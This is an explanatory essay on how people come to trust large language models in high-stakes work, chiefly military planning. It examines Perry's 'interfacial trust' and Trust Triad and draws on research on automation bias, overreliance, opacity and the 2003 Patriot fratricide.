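# Interfacial trust in large language models: how accuracy, transparency and accountability combine in high-stakes human-machine teams

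## What is interfacial trust?

Interfacial trust is the trust a person places in a large language model at the point where the two work together. The US Air Force officer Michael S. Perry introduced the term in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on when commanders should use such models in their decisions. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on an enormous body of writing that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The question of trust comes up wherever people rely on these programs for decisions that can cost lives, including in hospitals and military headquarters.

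Suppose an officer on a planning staff has two days to get a brigade across a river. The officer gives a model the commander's objective, the limits on fuel and time, and the terrain data. A minute later, the model returns three courses of action, the military's term for alternative plans, each with a supply estimate and a forecast of the enemy's response. Perry lists drafting courses of action, wargaming them and writing the orders that follow among the uses that government and commercial laboratories are already developing or have deployed. The officer and the model form a human-machine team, meaning that they share a task while a person keeps authority over the outcome. The officer prefers the second plan but cannot see how the model produced it.

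If that plan rests on a supply shortage the model made up, fuel goes to the wrong unit. If the plan is sound and the officer rejects it, the brigade loses hours it cannot spare. Drawing on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that automation bias replaces judgement with deference. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own view. They argue that over time it also erodes the commander's ability to take in a whole situation at a glance, an ability officers acquire only by using it.

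### The definition and its standing

Perry defines interfacial trust in two ways. In the body of the paper, it is the confidence a person places in a language model "to act as a reliable, ethical, and mission-aligned partner". The glossary defines it more broadly, as whatever trust a person forms in an AI model of any kind "at the point of interaction", as opposed to the trust people have in each other. On a strict reading, the first definition would exclude an officer who follows the model because its fuel estimates have been right all week but has never considered its ethics. The glossary definition would include this officer, and it is more useful for measuring trust because it leaves open what the trust consists of. The term comes from "interface", the point where two distinct systems meet. Perry chose it to mark a relationship between a person and a machine, rather than between peers.

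Perry, an officer who has spent most of his career in special operations flying the MC-130 transport, wrote the paper as part of a National Defense Fellowship at Georgia Tech. Air University Press accepted it in May 2025 and published it in March 2026, with the usual disclaimer that the opinions do not necessarily represent Air Force or Pentagon policy. The paper is not doctrine, and Perry says that no doctrine yet exists for fighting wars with help from language models.

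Nobody else appears to have taken up the term "interfacial trust", though many people are working on the problem it names. According to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The experts in Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*, add that the military has to prepare for fast and reckless enemy agents that may not work under the same oversight. Researchers at the Air Force's own laboratory approach the subject through older principles of human-machine interaction in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025). All three sources write simply of "trust".

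### Where the idea comes from

Perry bases the concept on theories of trust between people. He concedes that these theories do not fit machines perfectly, but thinks they will help commanders more than machine-specific frameworks alone, because the military already knows how to judge subordinates.

Perry draws on Daniel McAllister, an organisational scholar who in 1995 distinguished cognition-based from affect-based trust. Cognition-based trust rests on judgements about another person's competence, reliability and integrity, often formed by watching how they behave. Affect-based trust grows out of emotional bonds and goodwill. Perry models interfacial trust on the cognition-based kind. He says affect-based trust in a machine arises when users inappropriately treat it as a person.

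In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 exchanges between people and language models. Competence, warmth and cognitive empathy (roughly, the apparent grasp of what another person is thinking) all predicted how far people trusted the model. Product design explains some of this. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out that chatbots use the word "I", pause before replying in a way that can feel like thinking, and respond to follow-up questions. None of these features bears on whether a fuel estimate is right. Cognition-based trust is therefore a reasonable standard for officers to hold themselves to, but it doesn't fully describe how people come to trust a chatbot.

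The other main source is a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and F. David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts. *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, from the German research institute bidt, explains that this willingness holds whether or not the person can control the other party. It depends on how the person perceives the other party's ability (competence in the relevant domain), benevolence (good intentions towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to ethical principles).

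Perry partly follows this model. His "competence" is close to ability, and his "character" includes benevolence and integrity. He then adds control, which Mayer and his co-authors had kept separate from trust. According to *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), the more evidence people have that their expectations will come true, the less they need to trust. An officer who could check every line of the river-crossing plan before acting on it would hardly need to trust the model. Much of what Perry wants from trust is therefore verification, as his title partly suggests.

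Some research supports keeping character in the scheme. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes research on 20 AI systems in which performance and morality were both associated with overall trust, but their relative importance varied. Performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps, while morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. A model that proposes where a brigade should fight falls between the two, probably closer to the drones.

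Perry does not cite one of the most widely used definitions of trust in machines, which comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation. In their definition, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Parashou and others have since applied this definition to language models. It does not require partnership or ethics. Lee and See also focused on whether a person's trust matches what the machine can do, a question that is peripheral in Perry's interpersonal sources.

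### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In this literature, trust is an attitude the officer holds. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system that would justify that attitude, whether or not anyone holds it. Reliance is the officer's behaviour of acting on the system's output.

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance often do not occur together. Everett and colleagues argue that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice. Some people say they trust a system and then do not use it, while others rely on systems they say they trust less. In one study across several cultures, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. In an example from bidt, an employee with no video experience has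 to produce a promotional film by the next morning, so they let an AI tool generate it and post it under their own name. Lack of time and skill can explain that choice without any trust. An officer with two days to cross a river is in a similar position. A commander could use a log showing that a staff accepted 80 per cent of a model's plans to measure reliance, but would learn very little from it about trust and nothing about whether the staff was wise to accept the plans.

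To judge whether reliance was wise, one has to know whether the output was right.

| | Officer accepts the output | Officer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table sorts single decisions, while calibrated trust is a pattern across many decisions, in which trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 fuel estimates right, but only 60 of 100 forecasts of enemy movement. An officer who accepts everything makes 50 errors of overreliance, 40 of them on the forecasts. A more suspicious officer, who accepts the fuel estimates and rejects every forecast, cuts overreliance to 10 errors but rejects 60 correct forecasts. That makes 70 mistakes instead of 50, although the suspicious officer has a better idea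 of where the model is weak. Whether 70 is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The officer benefits from knowing the model's weakness by using that knowledge to decide what to check. If comparing the forecasts with other intelligence catches 30 of the 40 bad ones and lets the good ones through, 20 errors of overreliance remain across both tasks, and none of underreliance.

Lee and See, as summarised by bidt, name two further aspects of this, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sensitively trust responds to a change in the system's capabilities. An officer's trust has poor resolution if it doesn't change when the supplier swaps in a weaker model. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or situation, as when the officer trusts the system to different degrees on fuel and on forecasts. Perry makes a similar point with his dog, which he trusts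 not to take food off the table while he is in the room, but trusts much less once he leaves. He argues that a model that does well in research and development may likewise not do as well in combat.

The officer needs information to calibrate trust. Heersmink and colleagues argue that part of a system's trustworthiness is signalling what users can and cannot entrust to it. If the supplier does not disclose the training data, users struggle to tell which subjects the model handles well and where they need to be careful.

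### Does the word "trust" fit a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all; Everett and colleagues cite one who calls it "conceptual nonsense". The argument depends on a distinction between trust and mere reliance, which Manzini and colleagues set out. Relying on something means predicting how it will behave. An officer relies on a bridge to bear a tank because bridges of that type have borne tanks before. To trust a scout, the officer must also believe that the scout means well or will honour a commitment, and expect the scout to do what scouts ought to do. A scout who lies therefore betrays the officer, whereas a bridge that collapses only shows that the officer's prediction was wrong. A language model has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on this view it can fail people but not betray them, and they can rely on it but not trust it.

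One defence of the word "trust" is that trust in a machine is derivative: the officer trusts the people who built and tested it. This applies the concept to agents who can betray, but leaves the officer with many people to consider. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, describe military AI as an opaque assemblage of technologies rather than a single actor. The plan on the screen depends on the company that trained the model, the staff who supplied the intelligence and the contractor who connected the two, and the officer does not know most of them.

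Another answer appeals to experience. In work that Everett and colleagues describe, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people think, but it cannot show that their feeling of trust is appropriate. Manzini and colleagues are right that the feeling still matters, because people who feel they are in a relationship of trust can be exploited through it. They also argue that reliance, as the critics define it, requires a law-like regularity that AI systems often lack, whereas uncertainty is typical of trust. This argument seems weaker, because the weather is uncertain too, and the sensible response to an erratic machine is to rely on it less.

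Heersmink and colleagues define epistemic trust in a language model more modestly, as a willingness to accept its outputs as an aid to knowledge, in the expectation that it is competent at the task. Their definition does not involve motives. They compare the user to a layperson facing an expert whose methods the layperson cannot follow. The layperson can still consider evidence such as the expert's track record, possible biases and standing among other experts.

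In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) describes a different category error, which is mistaking social trust for interpersonal trust. Social trust depends on laws and technologies that make strangers and companies predictable. A customer can trust a parcel service in this sense, but it would be an error to treat the company as a friend. Manzini and colleagues report a related view among philosophers that when people cannot form beliefs about someone's motives, as with a doctor they have never met, they should look for assurance from certification, professional norms and law.

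The thin epistemic sense of trust is enough for the officer at the river, who has to decide whether to act on the plan. That depends on how likely the plan is to be right, how the officer could tell, and what happens if it is wrong. It doesn't require a view on whether software can betray anyone. Schneier's distinction does count against Perry's choice to start from trust between individuals. Social trust, with its rules and enforcement, looks like a closer fit for a product that the armed forces buy from a company.

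Perry takes both sides of the dispute in his own paper. Early on he proposes to treat language models as junior lieutenants, "flawed, capable, and in need of constant evaluation", and his main definition makes the model a partner. By the end he warns that models are "powerful tools—not teammates" and calls anthropomorphism an operational hazard. The charitable reading is that the lieutenant comparison is a method of asking of a model what one would ask of a new officer, without assuming anything about an inner life. Perry leans this way when he admits that a model does not have character in the traditional sense. But the comparison fails on accountability. Lieutenants know they can lose a promotion for giving reckless advice, and even Perry's dog behaves because someone is in the room. A model has no career to protect, so any sanction has to fall on the people who build, buy and use it.

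### The claim and its two readings

Perry's framework for judging a model, the Trust Triad, has three parts: character (whether the model's outputs fit military ethics and aims), competence (whether they are accurate and stay accurate under pressure) and control (whether people can understand, audit and override them). Transparency and accountability both belong to control. Perry proposes measures and weights for each part.

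The paper's central claim is that interfacial trust must come "not just through accuracy, but through transparency and accountability". Transparency here means how far the people concerned can understand and check how an output came about. Accountability means that identified people must answer for the result. Perry would have a commander ask "Can I understand why it recommended this course of action?" to test transparency, and ask whether they can trace the output to specific inputs and establish who is responsible if the system errs to test accountability. For fast-moving operations, he would instead have commanders rely on earlier vetting and leave the explanations for afterwards.

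One can read the claim as a psychological prediction that officers will withhold trust from a model, however accurate, if they cannot see how it works or if nobody is accountable for it, or as a standard that says they should. Perry moves between the two readings without saying so, and at one point combines them by writing that military leaders "do not—and should not—trust things they cannot understand".

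Experiments and surveys can test the psychological claim, and there is already reason to doubt it, since Everett and colleagues describe the findings on whether interpretable systems are trusted more as mixed. The standard needs different evidence, such as evidence that transparency helps people catch wrong answers or that accountability makes suppliers and users more careful. It also depends on what counts as warranted trust. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable on the evidence a person has from trust in something that is in fact trustworthy. A model might be right 99 times in 100 without the officer having any way to find that out. An officer who trusted it would be lucky, and would have no better reasons for that trust than a colleague who trusted a bad model.

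A single result could also count against one reading and in favour of the other. If officers followed opaque models without hesitation, Perry would be wrong about how people behave, but commanders would need his standard more.

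## Why is accuracy not enough?

A commander who replies to Perry that a model is nearly always right, and can be trusted on that basis alone, is assuming that "nearly always" is often enough for the decision at hand and that commanders have some way of knowing how often the model will be right in the conditions of that decision.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Suppose the officer at the river must either accept the model's plan unchecked or reject it. Let p be the chance that the plan is right, Cw the cost of accepting a wrong plan, and Cr the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting does harm only when the plan is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Rejecting does harm only when the plan is right, so its expected cost is p × Cr. The officer should therefore accept the plan unchecked only if

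p > Cw / (Cw + Cr)

If both mistakes do equal damage, the threshold is 0.5, and the officer should accept any plan that is more likely right than wrong. If sending fuel to the wrong unit would do 50 times as much damage as rejecting a good plan, the threshold rises to 50/51, or about 0.98. The officer should then check plans from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time before accepting them. If rejecting a good plan does 1 point of damage, accepting everything from this model does an average of 2.5 points per plan, compared with 0.95 for rejecting everything.

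The model may still be useful, because the officer can often check its plans. A check that reliably tells good plans from bad is the best choice here as long as the loss from checking is less than 0.95 units. The rule also allows an officer to follow a 95 per cent model unchecked whenever accepting a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may well be true for a crew with seconds to act on a missile warning, since ignoring a true warning could kill them.

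Real plans fit the rule only roughly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that model outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a plan may combine a sound fuel estimate with a doubtful forecast of what the enemy will do. Planners also cannot say exactly how much a lost hour or a lost vehicle matters. Still, the rule shows that no single accuracy figure is good enough for every decision.

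### Averages and individual answers

In the rule, p is the chance that this particular plan is right, but a supplier can usually quote only an average over many answers. Suppose a model's average is 99 per cent, above the officer's threshold. Out of 100 answers, 95 might be routine ones that it always gets right, and 5 might be unusual ones that it gets right only 80 per cent of the time. The officer should check those 5, but the average doesn't identify them. An average can also understate a model's accuracy on most of its work. A model that averages 95 per cent might be right 99 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of its work and 59 per cent on the rest. If the officer could tell which answers belonged to the larger group, they could be accepted unchecked.

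Two systems with almost the same average accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the second 29.6 per cent, probably because reviewers could single out the second system's errors more easily. The figures imply that each system failed on more than 24 per cent of its tasks without human help.

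Errors accumulate over long tasks. If a plan has ten steps and the model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all ten right is about 60 per cent. In practice the steps are often linked. An AI agent may store a wrong figure and reuse it later, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls contamination.

### Test scores and real users

Developers usually measure accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Perry worries that a model may do well in development and badly in combat. Medicine offers a carefully controlled example of such a drop, in which the unfamiliar condition was use by an ordinary person.

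*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received a written scenario, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

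When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high.

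The transcripts show that accuracy fell partly because participants often left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never added any more symptoms. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Many participants then failed to include the correct suggestion in their final answer. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than the models' unsorted suggestions.

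Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which is a cheaper way to test a chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, more often than the real participants did, and their results were at best weakly related to those of real people. A benchmark of trustworthiness,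 such as TrustLLM, has the same limitation if it tests the model without its users.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The participants were acting out a written scenario, without the fear or bodily sensations of a real patient. A staff officer would probably brief a model on a river crossing better than a layperson describes a headache. But the study cites earlier work in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only marginally better than unaided doctors, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In the acceptance rule, p should be the chance of a right answer given what this officer typed and how the officer read the reply.

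### Trust in answers that sound right

Bean's participants passed over a lot of correct advice. People also accept wrong advice, partly because a language model's wrong answers can read as well as its right ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users' confidence depends mainly on how a model presents its answer, including its language, density and style. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

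*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Perceived expertise and ethical risk were the two strongest predictors of trust, while transparency had a secondary effect. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than occasional users (3.43 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who did not (3.06 against 3.35). Confidence in ChatGPT's references, which are known to be unreliable, had the strongest correlation with overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, but some students may just have been more trusting in general.

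Experiments can separate trust from correctness more clearly, because the researcher decides when the AI is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

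Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. The table shows how often participants followed the advice when they opened the chat.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% |
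| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chat solved 71.0 per cent when the AI was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. These averages probably understate the chat's effect on those who used it, because they include the nearly half of trials on which participants never opened it. Participants with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 per cent against 65.3 per cent, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

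The 30-second limit lowered accuracy whether or not people had help. Without the AI, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Shaw and Nave found no statistically reliable evidence that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad, though the table might suggest it. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, accuracy depended largely on whether the AI was right. Under the time limit, they solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. A hurried staff with a good model may therefore do far better than one without a model, which makes such a tool attractive in war.

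In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants without reward or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. They solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, whereas people in the same condition solved 64.2 per cent without AI. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which of them helped. An officer may have a strong incentive to be right but often won't learn for days whether the forecast was any good.

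Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". The follow rates probably exaggerate it, because the wrong advice was always the tempting answer. People working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving that answer, and anyone who would have given it anyway counts as having followed the AI. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, is better evidence of the AI's effect on people's judgement. The experiments did not vary how fluent or confident the wrong answers sounded, so they can't show how much of the effect came from presentation.

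Trained operators may behave differently from these participants, who had no professional knowledge relevant to the puzzles, no experience with the system and little to lose. The AI was also rigged to be wrong half the time, whereas a deployed model makes fewer errors, and those errors don't always match the user's first guess. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw told Dolan (2026) that the experiments were a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a description of how people use AI in daily life.

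Wrong advice doesn't always make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions on which the model's confidence was low. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. How a system offers help probably matters, and the explanations and sources it provides may matter too.

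In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to over-rely on it. Each increase of one standard deviation in their score on a questionnaire about trust in AI multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5.

### Less checking as models improve

Better models make errors rarer, but people also check less when they expect fewer errors. Less checking weakens the main safeguard in many systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on people to evaluate the output.

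*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) gives a formal model of why this happens. A person receives a machine's recommendation and can either follow it or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort subtracts C from that, where C is less than a half. The person makes the effort only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is greater than C.

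Suppose that C is 0.1 and that every case is equally uncertain. If the machine is right 85 per cent of the time, the chance of error is 0.15, so the person checks every case and the pair is always right. If the machine is right 92 per cent of the time, the chance of error is 0.08, so the person stops checking and the pair is right only 92 per cent of the time, which makes the team with the better machine worse. In Dell'Acqua's full version, some cases are more uncertain than others, and a more precise machine increases the share of cases that the person accepts without checking. The loss disappears if the machine becomes perfect. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume that effort always leads to the right answer. This assumption exaggerates the benefit of a poor machine.

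He then hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability, with a bonus for accuracy. Some received recommendations from an algorithm that was about 85 per cent accurate, others from one that was about 75 per cent accurate, and both groups knew which they had. The recruiters with the better algorithm made less accurate decisions. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker algorithm's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had the better algorithm.

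This study is closer to the officer's situation than a puzzle is, because the participants were professionals doing their usual work. But the algorithm predicted a test score without any conversation, and nobody's life depended on the outcome. The finding is a reason to test the person and the model together. It isn't an argument for buying worse models, as HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* makes clear.

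In the formal model, a person who stops checking is behaving sensibly, because further checking would take more effort than preventing the remaining errors is worth. This becomes a problem when the errors would mostly harm someone else. A tired staff officer has to do all the work of another hour's checking, but a bad plan would mostly harm the brigade, so the officer may stop well before the brigade would want.

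People also miss rare errors even when they are trying to catch them. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on human vigilance shows that observers are more likely to miss a signal as signals become rarer and the watch grows longer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

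Whether greater accuracy makes a team safer depends on how much the staff's checking declines as the model improves, and that will differ from one task to another. If a model gets 10 per cent of 1,000 plans wrong and the staff catch 80 per cent of the errors, 20 bad plans get through. If a new model gets only 2 per cent wrong but the staff no longer catch any errors, the same number get through. The staff have saved a great deal of work, which has its own value, but the team is no safer. If they still catch half of the new model's errors, only 10 bad plans get through, which is a clear improvement.

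### The case for accuracy alone

If people are poor at judging individual answers, perhaps they should instead rely on systems that have passed thorough tests. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's work, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

The philosopher Alex John London made a fuller argument of this kind for medicine in 2019. Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this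 was false. If an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than the alternatives, insisting on one that people can understand leaves some patients undiagnosed. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this an argument from consistency, in which AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

Critics object that such systems detect correlations rather than causes, which makes them dangerous when nobody can interpret them. *Putting explainable AI in context* also reports the stronger objection that, in principle, an interpretable model could replace any opaque one. If so, patients would not have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. This claim is much less plausible for large language models than for programs that predict a single outcome from a table of patient data.

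One of London's own examples shows how demanding his position is. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The ranking matched the records, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. London answers that the model was accurate at predicting deaths, but nobody had validated it for deciding care. But the model would still have passed a test on past records. Only a trial in the intended use, or a person who noticed the odd ranking and understood it, would have revealed the danger.

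London therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would have to test it on varied data and find out when it fails. Before clinics adopted it, prospective trials would compare its effect on patients with that of standard care, and audits would continue after adoption. Bean's study was a step towards such a trial, although it measured people's decisions rather than their health, and all three chatbots failed it. A hospital following London's recommendations could not have approved them based on their exam scores.

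Armed forces could meet this standard for some tasks. The officer's threshold is an error rate below 2 per cent, and to be 95 per cent confident that a model meets it, a tester needs about 149 consecutive trials without an error. An army could collect that many fuel estimates from exercises and compare them with the fuel that units used. It can't test the model on 149 river crossings against the same enemy, and a real enemy will change its behaviour once it learns what the model tends to recommend. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, including tired staff, incomplete data and the time available. If the supplier then replaces the model, the results apply to a system the officer no longer has.

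Explanations may matter most where such a record is missing. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that doctors and patients may especially need them while a system is in development or newly introduced. Language models that draft courses of action are at that stage.

### The two readings of Perry's claim

The claim that trust requires transparency and accountability is a poor description of how people behave. Shaw and Nave's participants could not see how the chatbot worked and had no reason to think anyone would answer for its mistakes, yet they followed most of its wrong advice. Among the students in Edinburgh, transparency mattered less than apparent expertise. Soldiers may be warier than students and volunteers, but a commander shouldn't assume that staff will be cautious about a system just because they can't see how it works.

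The same results support the claim as a standard. People in these studies were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was a weak guide, so a feeling of trust is not good evidence that a model deserves it. The officer needs independent grounds to believe that p is above the threshold. London shows that a record of relevant tests can be enough, even without an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Officers could then trust some opaque models, whereas Perry remarks that leaders should not trust what they cannot understand. But officers can use a test record only if they can find out what the testers tried and under which conditions, and if someone must repeat the tests when the model or the mission changes.

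## How does opacity erode trust, and can it be reduced?

Opacity mainly damages trust by making it harder to calibrate. An officer who can't tell where a model tends to go wrong has no basis for trusting it more about fuel than about the enemy's next move. Opacity doesn't necessarily lower trust, since the puzzle experiments showed that people often trust systems they cannot see into. The remedy depends on whether a system is opaque because its workings are a trade secret or because its calculations take billions of steps.

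### Four kinds of opacity

Part of the difficulty is the computation itself. A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a network with billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Engineers who have the model can read every parameter, but they learn little from doing so. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. The officer at the river could not find out why the model's output favoured the second plan even if the supplier handed over the whole network.

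Suppliers also keep information to themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The American research institute Ai2 has published the training data, code and parameters of its two models in that group, whereas ByteDance has not disclosed even the size of its model. Openness like Ai2's would let a tester check whether the training data had anything to do with river crossings, but it would not make the computation easier to read.

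A staff may not know which system it is using, either. The company that trained the model, the contractor that installed it and the unit that supplies its documents can each change something without telling the others, and the screen will look the same. Researchers have this problem too. Young used the models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. When DeepSeek-R1 scored very differently from an earlier test, Young could not rule out that someone had updated it since.

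Finally, the interface usually shows one answer. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different plan the next time. If a model recommends the northern ford in 6 runs out of 10 and the southern one in 4, an officer who asks once sees a single, confident plan. Asking three times would reveal the disagreement 72 per cent of the time, since the chance that all three answers match is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 0.28. AI may also determine what information people process without revealing what it left out, as Balis and O'Neill (2022) point out in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the British defence think tank RUSI.

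Repeating a question can expose unstable answers but not mistakes the model makes consistently. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short computer program. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the wrong range for the program's random numbers. A user who asked three times would probably have received the same wrong answer each time and felt reassured.

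Secrecy, unannounced changes and interfaces that show only one answer all result from decisions by suppliers and buyers. An army could write a contract that lets its testers see the training data, forbids changes without notice and requires the interface to show how far repeated answers agree, although no contract can make the model's computation readable. The army might pay more for these terms and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

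### How trust goes wrong

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reviews research on human-machine teams for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that people tend to start with high expectations of software that advises them. Operators who know the software's weak points can lower their expectations for particular tasks, but those who don't may keep them high for every task until something visibly goes wrong.

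In the meantime, errors get through. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that the harder it is to separate the factors behind a machine's solution, the more likely operators are to accept it without question. They also describe a fatal example from Iraq, where on 2 April 2003 the US Patriot system, a highly automated missile defence, classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

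Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The operators had too little training in telling friendly aircraft from missiles, so they probably could not judge well when the system might confuse the two. Opacity was only one cause. The operators were also junior, the army's air defence culture encouraged trust in the technology, and everyone was expecting chemical attacks. According to Balis and O'Neill, the army had already returned part of the decision to people after the system shot down a British Tornado, but this did not prevent the second accident.

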